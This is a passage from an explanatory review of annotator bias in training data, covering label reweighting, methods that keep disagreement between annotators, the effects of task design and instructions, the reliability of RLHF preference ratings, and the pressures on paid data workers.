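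They tested PAIR in a simulation based on 3,000 English-language tweets, each with 15 labels for offensive language and 15 for hate speech. For each tweet, they drew 12 of each at random. Half of the simulated annotators are type A and half are type B. If p is the share of the 12 original annotators who flagged a tweet, a type A annotator flags it with probability p − β and a type B annotator with probability p + β, limited to between 0 and 1. They varied β, the size of the bias, from 0.05 to 0.30.

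At β = 0.2, a tweet that half the population finds offensive gets the same 30% and 70% as the village comment. The last column gives the expected result for that tweet in each of the four training datasets:

| Training dataset | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet | Expected share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Unbalanced, nine labels | 6 | 3 | 43% |
| Unbalanced, twelve labels | 9 | 3 | 40% |
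| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each entered twice | 50% |

PAIR started from the unbalanced dataset with nine labels. Type A makes up two-thirds of those labels and half the population, so its weight is 0.75, and type B's is 1.5. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so the researchers kept the type A labels and added one copy of each type B label.

They then trained RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification, five times on each dataset. They measured calibration as the average gap between the model's predicted probability and the true share of annotators who flagged a tweet. They also measured F1, which scores only the final yes-or-no decisions.

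For offensive language, the PAIR models were about as well calibrated as those trained on representative data, whatever the value of β. The models trained on unbalanced data were worse, and their calibration error grew with β. F1 barely differed between the four datasets. A skewed pool might lower a predicted probability from 90% to 80% without changing the label from "offensive". A company that checked only F1 would have missed this miscalibration, which matters if moderators use the probabilities to decide what to read first.

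PAIR brought no clear gain for hate speech, which annotators flagged only about 17% of the time. With so few positive labels, many type A probabilities were already at or near zero. When the researchers repeated the test on tweets that 40% to 60% of annotators had flagged, PAIR improved calibration for both hate speech and offensive language.

The experiment shows that copying labels can work when its assumptions hold. The simulated annotators differed only by type, the researchers knew everyone's type, and every tweet had three type B labels to copy. A real pool may meet none of these conditions. The copies also add no new opinions. By Kish's formula, the 12 labels in the adjusted dataset are equivalent to eight independent ones, fewer than the original nine. The researchers built the "population" from crowdworkers' labels, so the test did not involve an outside population.

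Nobody seems to have published a test of PAIR on a real annotator pool. HUMAINE, a comparison of chatbots, applies census weights to real people's ratings, but the weights adjust a score rather than a training set. How to use weights in training was the other open question in Eckman's talk.

### Recording who the annotators were

No one can detect or correct a skewed pool without knowing who was in it. *Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) observed that companies and researchers often choose crowdworkers by quality scores, with little regard for their backgrounds. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers from 2020–2025, describes the same practice and lists past accuracy, speed and low disagreement as the usual criteria. Selecting for low disagreement can itself skew the pool, because it removes people who label differently from the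 majority.

Denton and colleagues recommended that dataset creators consider publishing summary figures on annotators' sociodemographics, along with each annotator's labels. CrowdWorkSheets turned such advice into a questionnaire. Its questions include whether the creators selected annotators by sociodemographics, whether those characteristics may have affected the labels, and whether the pool includes the communities that a model trained on the data will affect. To answer the last question, creators have to say whom the dataset is for.

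Reporting of annotators' demographics has become more common but is still uncommon. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers reported annotators' age for 0.8% of tasks and gender for 1.0% in 2018–2021, and each for 7% to 8% in 2022–2025. Reporting of country of residence rose from 11.9% to 14.7%, while reporting of country of origin reached only 2.9%. Papers on subjective matters such as hate speech and humour reported demographics somewhat more often than others, but their reporting was no more complete overall. The main association for NLP research introduced a checklist in 2022 that asks authors about annotation, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no clear jump afterwards. Reporting had been improving before the checklist and improved more slowly after it.

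Fuller records carry risks for the annotators. Kunilovskaya and colleagues present Haber and colleagues' 2023 dataset of online attacks as an example of thorough reporting. It had 14 annotators, and the description mentions one who identified as Minang, one as Javanese and one as being from Flores, an Indonesian island. A colleague or relative might recognize someone in a pool that small. Díaz and colleagues also warn of "predatory inclusion", in which a project gathers data from marginalized people without enough care for how others will use it.

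Some crowdworkers protect themselves by giving false answers about who they are, and this can fill a quota for a small group with people who don't belong to it. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 workers grew up in a village, and that 3% of the other 980 falsely say they did. The company will find about 49 workers who say they grew up in a village, and about 29 of them will not have.

Publishing only summary figures protects annotators better, but outsiders can then see a skew without being able to correct it, because reweighting requires knowing which group each label came from. Eckman, Ma and colleagues note that even the weights can identify people, since they derive from the same attributes. The creators could reweight the data themselves and release only the result, but anyone who wanted to use the dataset for a different population would then have to accept the creators' choice.

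## The view that disagreement between annotators should be kept

When a company merges its annotators' labels, it loses information even if the annotator pool is perfectly representative. Suppose 55% of the news site's readers find the "village genius" comment toxic. With enough annotators, the majority vote will almost certainly be "toxic", and the classifier will learn nothing about the other 45%. Perspectivists would keep the differing labels instead of merging them.

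*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a weak form of this view from a strong one. Under the weak form, developers collect many people's judgments but may still combine them, for example with a weighted vote. Under the strong form, they keep every label through training or testing, which usually requires new methods.

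### What a merged label loses

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) proposed the term "human label variation" because "disagreement" implies that two views can't both hold. Plank accepts a single label for questions on which people mostly agree, such as whether an image contains a bird. For toxicity, a single label distorts both the training data and the test. The test penalizes a classifier as much for siding with the two annotators who saw only teasing in the village comment as for missing a comment that all five found toxic.

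Talk of "biased annotators" can hide this problem. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, point out that "biased" has both a statistical and a social meaning. If the average label counts as the truth, anyone who regularly departs from it is statistically biased by definition, whether or not they are prejudiced. If the lone villager is right about the comment, the average label may reflect the other annotators' prejudice.

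*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) argues that merging labels can also make the training data inconsistent. Suppose two comments contain the same sneer, which 60% of readers find toxic, and a separate random group of five readers labels each comment. Even if every reader is consistent, the two majority labels will differ 43% of the time, which gives the classifier contradictory examples to learn from.

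Basile and colleagues extend the argument to medicine, where experts also disagree. They cite a study of ovarian cancer slides in which agreement on grading was only 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But low agreement can't show that several answers are valid, because people also disagree on difficult questions that have one right answer.

### Training on the spread of labels

The simplest way to keep disagreement is to train on the share of annotators who chose each label, known as a soft label. If three of five annotators flag the village comment, its target is 0.6 instead of 1. Training then adjusts the classifier to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy,

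−[q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

where q is the target and p is the predicted probability of "toxic". The two kinds of target reward different predictions:

| Predicted probability of "toxic" | Penalty with majority label (q = 1) | Penalty with soft label (q = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.85 |

With the majority label, the classifier does best by being certain. With the soft label, it does best by predicting 60%.

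*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) tested soft labels, which preserve disagreement between annotators, on 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments in that dialect were sexist. Soft labels barely changed how well the classifiers matched the majority label overall. They brought predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on contested comments, but moved them further away on unanimous ones. The classifiers also could not reliably identify which comments were contested.

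Part of that failure may come from having so few annotators. If readers are evenly split on a comment, three annotators will all agree by chance a quarter of the time, so some divisive comments will look unanimous in the data. Three labels can show that people disagree, but they give only a rough estimate of how much.

### One output per annotator

A soft label of 0.6 doesn't record who disagreed. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept that information by training one model to predict each annotator's label separately. Their multi-task model works as follows:

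1. A language model, BERT, turns the comment into a list of 768 numbers.
2. A small output layer for each annotator uses those numbers to predict that person's label.
3. During training, the model compares its predictions only with the labels that exist, since each annotator saw only some comments. Every comparison also adjusts the shared language model.
4. For a new comment, the model predicts a label for every annotator. Developers can then take a majority vote or keep the predictions separate.

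The main test used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labeled for hate speech. Nearly all posts had at least three labels. The researchers compared each model's predictions with the annotators' majority label. The multi-task model had an F1 of 0.595 and took 22 minutes to train, compared with 0.573 and 20 minutes for a model trained on majority labels. Training a separate model for each annotator took 158 minutes and gave an F1 of only 0.535, because some annotators had labeled too few posts.

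The results for emotions in Reddit posts were weaker. The multi-task model did better than the standard one on two of six emotions and worse on four. Some of the 82 annotators had labelled fewer than 100 training posts, and some had never marked a given emotion as present. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the multi-task model did better on four emotions, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped. The method seems to need a fairly small group of people who each label many posts.

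Separate predictions can also be used to measure uncertainty, by multiplying the share of predicted "yes" labels by the share of "no" labels. The result is zero when the predictions are unanimous and 0.25 when they split evenly. On the Gab posts, it averaged 0.049 when the model matched the majority label and 0.170 when it didn't, so a company could send the uncertain cases to a moderator. This measure tracked actual disagreement better than standard uncertainty measures did, but the correlation was only about 0.47, so it would still miss many contested posts.

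### A jury chosen by the user

A website for farmers may not want the judgment of an average annotator. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a classifier whose user decides whose judgment to follow. The user fills 12 seats by specifying groups or individuals, for example six city people and six villagers. The system then takes these steps:

1. It predicts how each annotator in the dataset would rate the comment, based on the text, the annotator's groups and what it has learned from that person's past ratings.
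2. It draws 100 random juries that fit the user's specification.
3. It averages the predicted ratings within each jury.
4. It returns the median of those averages as the verdict and shows how much the juries differed.

In the earlier example, 30% of city readers and 70% of village readers found the comment toxic. A jury of ten city readers and two village readers would cast 4.4 of its 12 votes for "toxic" on average. A jury of two city readers and ten village readers would cast 7.6. Taking the median protects the verdict from bad predictions for a few jurors, but not from an error that affects the predictions for most of them.

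Gordon and colleagues trained the system on 107,620 social media comments. Five annotators had rated the toxicity of each comment from 0 to 4. There were 17,280 annotators in all, and most had rated only 20 comments. On new comments, the system's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction for everyone, was off by 0.90. Using only the annotators' groups reduced the error to 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals.

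The standard classifier was also less accurate for some groups than for others. Its error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, while the jury system's errors were 0.65 and 0.62.

The researchers then asked online moderators to design juries and analysed 16 of them. On average, these juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as juries with the original pool's makeup would have had. Their verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6% of decisions, mostly on comments that annotators had disagreed about more than usual. These results show that the system can change decisions, but not that the new decisions are better. Some of the changes may also come from differences between the two models, because the comparison did not include a jury with the original pool's makeup.

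A user can also choose a jury that will give the result they want. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier, and recommend publishing each jury's composition. They also warn that companies could use juries to avoid responsibility for moderation decisions. Unlike real jurors, the annotators never see the comment or discuss it, and they can't correct a bad prediction of their views.

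Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, built a system that doesn't need a user to choose the jury. One part identifies the group a comment targets, and another predicts how annotators from that group would rate it. For the village comment, it would predict the village annotators' ratings. On the dataset that Gordon and colleagues used, the system's error in predicting the targeted group's average rating was 22% lower than that of a model that ignored who the annotators were.

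The system predicted individual ratings from annotators' demographics and their answers to questions about life online, such as whether they had seen or experienced toxic content. Either source alone reduced the error from 0.88 to 0.79, and both together reduced it to 0.69. Companies may therefore be able to predict differing views without asking for as much sensitive information. Researchers disagree about whether demographics predict labels in general.

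### Removing careless labels

Keeping every label also keeps the careless ones. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, cites research in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Someone who answers the same question differently the second time may have no stable view to preserve. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues suggest that gold questions can still help if nobody could reasonably disagree about them, but these questions don't show which labels on a contested comment are mistakes.

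*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) adapts Dawid and Skene's error-correction approach to keep disagreement between groups of annotators. Its model gives every comment a separate true label for each group. It assumes that each annotator either reports their own group's label or answers carelessly, according to a personal habit such as always clicking "not toxic". It uses the pattern of answers to estimate each group's labels and how often each annotator is careless. For example, if the groups are villagers and city people, and several careful villagers flag a comment that the city people don't, the model can keep both labels.

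Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data, with 150 annotators, 500 items and five labels per item. A fifth of the annotators formed a minority whose true labels sometimes differed from the majority's. NUTMEG's estimates of annotators' reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older model that assumes each item has one true label for everyone. The simulation favoured NUTMEG because the simulated annotators behaved exactly as NUTMEG assumes.

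The views of small groups remained difficult to recover. When the minority made up 30% of the pool, five labels per item were enough to recover its views with 92% accuracy. At 10%, the same accuracy required more than 15 labels per item. An annotator who was the only member of their group would be harder still, because the model would have no similar annotator to compare them with and couldn't tell whether they were perceptive or careless.

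On real data, Ivey and colleagues used NUTMEG to clean labels before training classifiers to predict each group's spread of answers. For politeness, this worked better than majority voting, MACE or keeping every label, but for offensiveness there were no significant differences. They suggest that views of offensiveness in this dataset did not vary systematically by group. NUTMEG can't preserve disagreement within a group, because it assumes that each group has one true answer for each item. If villagers are split on the village comment, NUTMEG treats the smaller side as careless.

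### Specialized networks for different groups

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) presents DEM-MoE, a model that allows for differences within groups. It contains several small networks called experts. For each prediction, the model combines the text with what it has learned about the annotator and their demographic groups. A selector scores the experts, picks the top two or three, and adds their outputs, weighted by score. One expert might specialize in older annotators' judgments, while another handles a combination of age and education.

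Xu and colleagues compared DEM-MoE with five other models on five datasets. DEM-MoE was the most accurate for every demographic group on the toxicity ratings that Gordon and colleagues used. It also did well on offensive language and doctor-patient conversations. Specialized experts are useful only if the groups judge differently, and a fine-tuned general language model did better on a chatbot safety dataset where demographics were only weakly related to people's ratings.

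These results mostly concern new texts rather than new annotators, because in four of the datasets at least 85% of the test annotators had also appeared in training. The researchers also tried filling in missing labels for small groups by telling a language model to answer as a member of the group. The model's labels matched human labels only moderately well, and the best way to combine the two depended on the dataset.

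### Testing whether a task has one truth

To tell mistakes about one truth from reports of several, Chew and colleagues propose that annotators review one another's labels and accept or reject each one. A statistical model then breaks down the log-odds that a reviewer accepts a label:

overall level + labeller effect + reviewer effect + item effect + labeller–reviewer pair effect

If most of the variation comes from the items, some items confuse everyone, and it makes sense to look for one truth. If most of it comes from annotators, or from pairs who regularly accept or reject each other's labels, several truths become more plausible.

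They applied the test to VariErr, the same 500 sentence pairs they had used to fit their formula for labels. The four annotators decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For example, one reader may say that "A musician is performing for an audience" follows from "A man is playing a guitar on stage", while another may object that the first sentence doesn't mention an audience. The annotators explained their answers, and two months later they reviewed all the answers and explanations without knowing who had written them.

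Chew and colleagues first analysed errors under two definitions of truth. The table gives the standard deviation of each source of error on the log-odds scale:

| What counts as an error | Variation between items | Variation between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| The label differs from the consensus | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| The annotator later rejects their own label | 0.05 | 1.19 |

The odds that annotators would depart from the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others, but the odds that they would reject their own labels were about a third lower. People tended to stand by their answers even where others disagreed, as perspectivists would expect. The nine-fold figure is less informative because the researchers used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguous items.

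In the review test, the variance was 1.16 for reviewers, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for labellers. Chew and colleagues conclude that several truths describe VariErr better than one. The evidence is more mixed, because items varied almost as much as reviewers, and some reviewers may simply have been stricter than others. The large annotator figure in the table shows that some people rejected their own labels much more often than others did, which could mean they were less careful. Four people are also too few to estimate such differences precisely.

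Chew and colleagues call their test "evidence toward, not a proof of" human label variation. They note that two annotators may regularly agree because they had the same training or use the same shortcut.

### One decision and a limited budget

Even if a comment has several valid readings, a moderation system must either remove it or leave it up. Perspectivists can postpone that choice until after the model has made its predictions. Using the same multi-task model, a children's forum could remove a comment when a third of the predicted labels are "toxic", while a political forum could require a majority. Either rule still goes against some annotators' labels, but each forum can state its rule and change it without retraining the model.

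Judging whether the resulting decision is good is harder. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues note that most perspectivist papers still test their models against majority labels, because researchers have few other ways to score a single answer. The choice of test can change which system ranks first. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe a 2023 competition to detect sexism in English and Spanish tweets, with six annotators per tweet. The team that ranked first against majority labels came 14th to 16th when the organizers scored systems against the spread of labels.

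Collecting enough labels is also expensive. Basile and colleagues suggest at least 12 annotators per item for yes-or-no questions. At that rate, a budget of 60,000 labels would cover 5,000 comments, compared with 12,000 at five labels each. Plank hypothesizes that models may need fewer items if each has richer labels. The work may also be divided unevenly, because if every comment needs several village annotators and the pool contains few, those few must label many more comments than the other annotators.

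Grouping annotators can make training more efficient. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters people who tend to give the same labels, then trains on the clusters instead of on each person. Across several datasets, this predicted labels better than majority voting or modelling every annotator separately. The method still requires enough labels from each person to identify who agrees with whom.

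## The view that the task and its designers cause the bias

Before anyone labels the "village genius" comment, the news site has to word the question, choose examples, lay out the screen, set the pay and decide whose work to reject. People who use error models, reweighting or perspectivist classifiers take these decisions as given. Researchers who blame the task think that many of the patterns others attribute to annotators come from these decisions.

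Survey researchers have decades of evidence that small design choices change answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertising on television than when asked whether it should "allow" it, although the choice is the same. Wording affects answers about opinions more than answers about facts, so toxicity labels should be more sensitive to it than labels for items on a till receipt.

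### Examples that annotators copy

Annotators often write data as well as label it. To build a reading test for language models, for instance, researchers show crowdworkers a few examples and ask them to write questions about a passage. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, suspected that crowdworkers copy the examples. They looked for the most common phrase pattern among the examples in the instructions for each of 14 English-language benchmarks, most of them question-answering tests. That pattern appeared in an average of 73% of a benchmark's examples, and in about 61% of the items that crowdworkers then wrote.

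In a dataset about how long events last, all three examples shown to crowdworkers used "how long", and so did 88% of the questions they wrote. Crowdworkers sometimes exaggerated the pattern in the examples. In another dataset, 36% of the examples asked for a name, but 59% of the crowdworkers' questions did.

To check whether people tend to phrase such questions that way anyway, Parmar and colleagues collected new questions for two of the datasets without showing any examples, and the patterns became much rarer.

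The copying can also make models look better than they are. Parmar and colleagues trained language models on seven of the datasets, using only questions that followed the pattern. The smaller models had an average F1 of 55.9 out of 100 on new questions with the pattern and 42.2 on questions without it. After training on both kinds of question, they scored 56.4 and 52.4. The larger models had smaller gaps, but even they were tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of how today's models would do. Still, about 62% of test questions followed the pattern, so a benchmark's overall score depends heavily on one phrasing that its designers happened to choose.

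Recruiting a different pool would not have prevented this, because the crowdworkers were following the examples they were given. Adding examples may not be enough either, since crowdworkers exaggerated the pattern even in some datasets with relatively many examples. Parmar and colleagues suggest building up a varied collection of examples during the project and showing each annotator a different random selection.

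### The same tweets on five screens

Kern and colleagues tested whether screen layout alone could change labels. They recruited 917 US crowdworkers through Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of five layouts. All the workers got the same definitions and examples, and judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. The same 3,000 tweets were used in every layout, and three workers labeled each tweet in each layout.

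| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for the whole batch, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for the whole batch, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

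Annotators were randomly assigned to layouts, so their backgrounds are unlikely to explain these differences. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, possibly because an annotator who has ticked one box can move on without thinking about the other. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is also the most common in practice, since it needs the fewest clicks.

The order of the questions also mattered. Annotators who answered one question for a whole batch of up to 50 tweets, then went through the batch again with the other question, flagged fewer tweets in whichever category came second, perhaps because they were tired. The size of such effects is hard to predict. In an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues, annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The difference was only 1.4 percentage points in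 the closest comparison in the later study, between the two layouts that used two screens per tweet.

The researchers then trained the language model BERT on each set of labels and tested every version against the combined labels from all five layouts. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets. The model trained on single-screen labels scored 77.2%, and the other four scored between 79.2% and 80.2%. For hate speech, all five scored between 68.1% and 70.4%. These differences are small, but the models' predictions differed more than the scores suggest. For offensive language, agreement between the single-screen model's predictions and those of the other models was 0.68 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 among the other four.

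A badly designed form adds error if every tweet has one true label, but if all five sets of labels are equally valid, redesigning the form has changed what "offensive" means. Either way, a researcher who compares two annotator pools that used different forms could easily mistake the effect of the form for a difference between the annotators.

### Rules and opinions

The question "Is this comment toxic?" can mean "Does it break our rules?" or "Do you find it toxic?" *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls a task prescriptive if annotators must apply one set of rules, and descriptive if they should give their own opinions. These roughly match Coyne's roles of applying the designers' judgment and giving evidence of a community's opinion, and either can be useful. Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets are neither,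 because their creators never decided which they wanted.

They showed the difference with 60 annotators, whom they split at random into three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts:

- One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" On average, two annotators agreed on 73.9% of posts. That is a Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, of only 0.20.
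- Another group had to say whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, and received detailed guidelines. Agreement rose to 93.7%, with a kappa of 0.78.
- The remaining group got the question about criteria but only a short definition. Agreement was 72.5%, with a kappa of 0.15.

Asking annotators to apply criteria therefore made no difference until they received the criteria. Those given only a short definition seem to have relied on their own views, and they disagreed about much the same posts as the group that had been free to judge for themselves.

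A badly specified task can create apparent bias. Suppose the news site's policy treats mockery of someone's origins as toxic, but the instructions mention only rudeness. As before, 70% of village annotators and 30% of city annotators flag the village comment. The city annotators have an error rate of 70% under the policy, but the villagers look oversensitive if the reference is the majority label of a mostly urban pool. Neither group knew the policy. If 95% of both groups would flag the comment after reading the policy, the entire 40-point gap comes from the instructions.

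A company can make the mistake of asking workers for opinions but grading them as right or wrong. Miceli and Posada collected 210 instruction documents for *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), a study of data work in Venezuela and Argentina. One included the line "We value your individual opinion" but ended with a warning that workers who gave low-quality responses would "be banned and not paid". A worker with an unusual opinion can't tell whether they would be punished for giving it.

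Whether annotators are meant to apply rules or give their opinions also determines which corrections make sense. In a prescriptive task, disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, so error models are appropriate. In a descriptive task, error models would remove the differences of opinion that the task was designed to collect.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes making prescriptive tasks easier to check by having annotators record which guideline they used for each label. Most projects do not keep this information. With it, the company could see whether two people who disagreed about the village comment had relied on different rules or had read the same rule differently.

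### Answers with no opinion behind them

A descriptive task works only if annotators have opinions to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that they often don't. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that, on some issues, people who answered the same question twice, months apart, gave nearly random answers. Respondents may answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four types, shown here with examples of people who rated the same chatbot reply more than once:

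| Type of answer | What lies behind it | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | A routine greeting got 10, 50 and 100 | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | An opinion made up on the spot, which depends on what comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with care |
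| Measurement artifact | A fault in the task or in how someone did it | A reply that only repeated the user's words got 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not yet firm | A reply that condemned anyone who leads an insurrection got 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

To tell these apart, a company can check whether people give consistent answers. It can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of two replies, or ask about several items that involve the same value. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such comparisons in two existing datasets: PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

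They first found pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. By that measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem, because in some pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other. Stronger evidence comes from three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing in different words, where 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave the maximum score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to a reworded version.

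In PRISM, the researchers also examined 44 cases in which the same person had given identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine preference. The researchers had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% classed as non-attitudes can't be generalized to all of PRISM's ratings.

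In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half, so the inconsistent answers did not cancel out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

The flipped verdicts may not be better. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the link between consistency and severity could come from the scale. Removing inconsistent people also leaves a stricter pool, which may not resemble the target population. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

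Annotators' personal characteristics explained almost none of the inconsistency in their answers. The researchers tested demographic, ideological and psychological measures and found no moderate or large effects. A company therefore can't avoid the problem by recruiting different annotators, but it can change the task. Surveys get very different results when people can answer "I don't know", but annotators who are forced to choose between chatbot replies don't have that option. Repeating even a small share of items would show which questions get unstable answers.

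Consistency checks miss annotators who misunderstand the question the same way every time. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Both will pass every check, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values. The company can discover the misunderstanding only by asking annotators how they read the instructions.

### Annotators under strain

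An annotator's judgment may also shift over a day or a month of distressing work. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose auditing for this shift. They suspect that people under sustained strain come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and validation, and that chatbots then learn this preference.

Suppose that two replies would normally be equally popular, that 20% of labels come from people under strain, and that strain makes them 15 points more likely to choose the comforting reply. It will win

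50% + 0.2 × 15% = 53% of comparisons.

Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't bring this figure back to 50%. A reward model that fits the labels exactly will score the comforting reply higher by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. In an idealized version of the final training step, this difference multiplies the odds of producing the comforting reply by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. At λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

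Shared working conditions can also make a pool of annotators look more reliable than it is. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent people. Nobody has measured this correlation among the people who rate chatbot replies.

In the audit, analysts would check whether preferences drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts, after accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions. Stable preferences would weaken the hypothesis. Outsiders can test some predictions on finished chatbots, such as whether a model is unusually validating only when users are in distress. Even a positive result would be ambiguous, because a company may have made its chatbot comforting on purpose. Testing directly whether exposure to distressing material changes an annotator's preferences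 requires records that only the companies have. For now, the evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators, and there is no direct evidence that strain has changed preference data.

### Guessing what the client wants

Pay and rejection rules give annotators a reason to report something other than their own judgment. Gonzalo, a platform worker whom Miceli and Posada interviewed, had to label hateful posts for a client whose examples covered only simple cases. He said that a demand to kick Latinos out would not count as hateful, although a Latino would read it differently. "If they don't consider something hateful, they will mark your work as wrong", he explained. Using his own knowledge could therefore cost him money. Platform workers also had no way to send feedback to the client.

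Annotators guess what clients want even without written threats. Miceli and colleagues did fieldwork at two annotation companies for *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), where they watched an Argentine team sort vehicles at a petrol station. The client had let the team choose its own categories. "We try to guess what the client would value the most", said Nati, who checked the team's work. Her colleague Elisabeth recalled feeling certain of her labels on an earlier job until the client corrected them, and she concluded that she "had been wrong all along".

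Some annotators did not feel pressured. Several found clear instructions helpful, and many thought the labels were obvious. Ali, who worked for the other company, in Bulgaria, sorted photographs of faces by age, sex and ethnicity, and told the researchers, "It's not difficult, it's easy!" No one on his team had asked him about the categories. High agreement on such a task may show only that the annotators accepted the client's categories, even though it is doubtful that a photograph can reveal someone's ethnicity.

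Munir and colleagues, who reviewed 346 papers, call it "performative alignment" when workers who fear losing their pay suppress their own cultural judgments and guess what the requester wants. The review also cites research in which volunteers were often more accurate than paid workers on specialized material, perhaps because the volunteers cared about the subject and had no reason to rush. Munir and colleagues recommend paying workers by time instead of by the piece, letting them refuse projects without penalty, and involving them in writing the guidelines.

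US workers describe similar pressures. In the survey of 160 workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 86% said the standards for staying in good standing were somewhat or very unclear, and 31% had been suspended, usually without pay. A worker at the contractor Telus said they had five minutes to check a video that could last three hours, and "if you go over, you're just not getting paid for it". A former Outlier worker said the projects were "subjective but they like to say it is objective". The survey spread through social media and worker networks, so it may overrepresent people with grievances. But the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers research their own workplaces, includes similar accounts of opaque rules and strict time limits in Brazil and of inadequate training in Syria.

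Guessing what the client wants distorts the data when the client wants opinions, or when workers know something that the client doesn't, as Gonzalo did. In a prescriptive task, giving the client the answers they want is close to what workers are hired to do, and the client's main mistake is making them guess. The size of the distortion is uncertain, because interviews can't show what the same people would have answered without the threat. A better test would randomly assign annotators to different pay and rejection rules, as Kern and colleagues did with screens, and compare the labels.

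### What better design leaves behind

Differences between annotators can persist even when they all have the same instructions. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, people with detailed guidelines still disagreed about 6% of the time. Guidelines can't cover every case, and even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Röttger and colleagues also cite Sap and colleagues, who found racial bias in hate speech labels. Instructions aimed at this bias reduced it but did not remove it. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend a diverse pool of annotators even for tasks that discourage personal opinions.

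To find out how much of a gap comes from the task, the news site could randomly give half of each group the short instructions and half the full policy. Suppose that 30% of city annotators and 70% of village annotators flag the village comment with the short instructions, and 85% and 95% do so with the full policy. The full policy would then have closed 30 points of the 40-point gap. The remaining 10 points would come from differences in how the two groups apply the same rule. Röttger and colleagues measured agreement across everyone who had the same instructions, so their experiment can't show how large that remainder usually is.

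If the site is collecting opinions, good design can ensure that both groups answer the same question, have enough time, and can say that they have no view. Any remaining difference between villagers and city people is part of the result.

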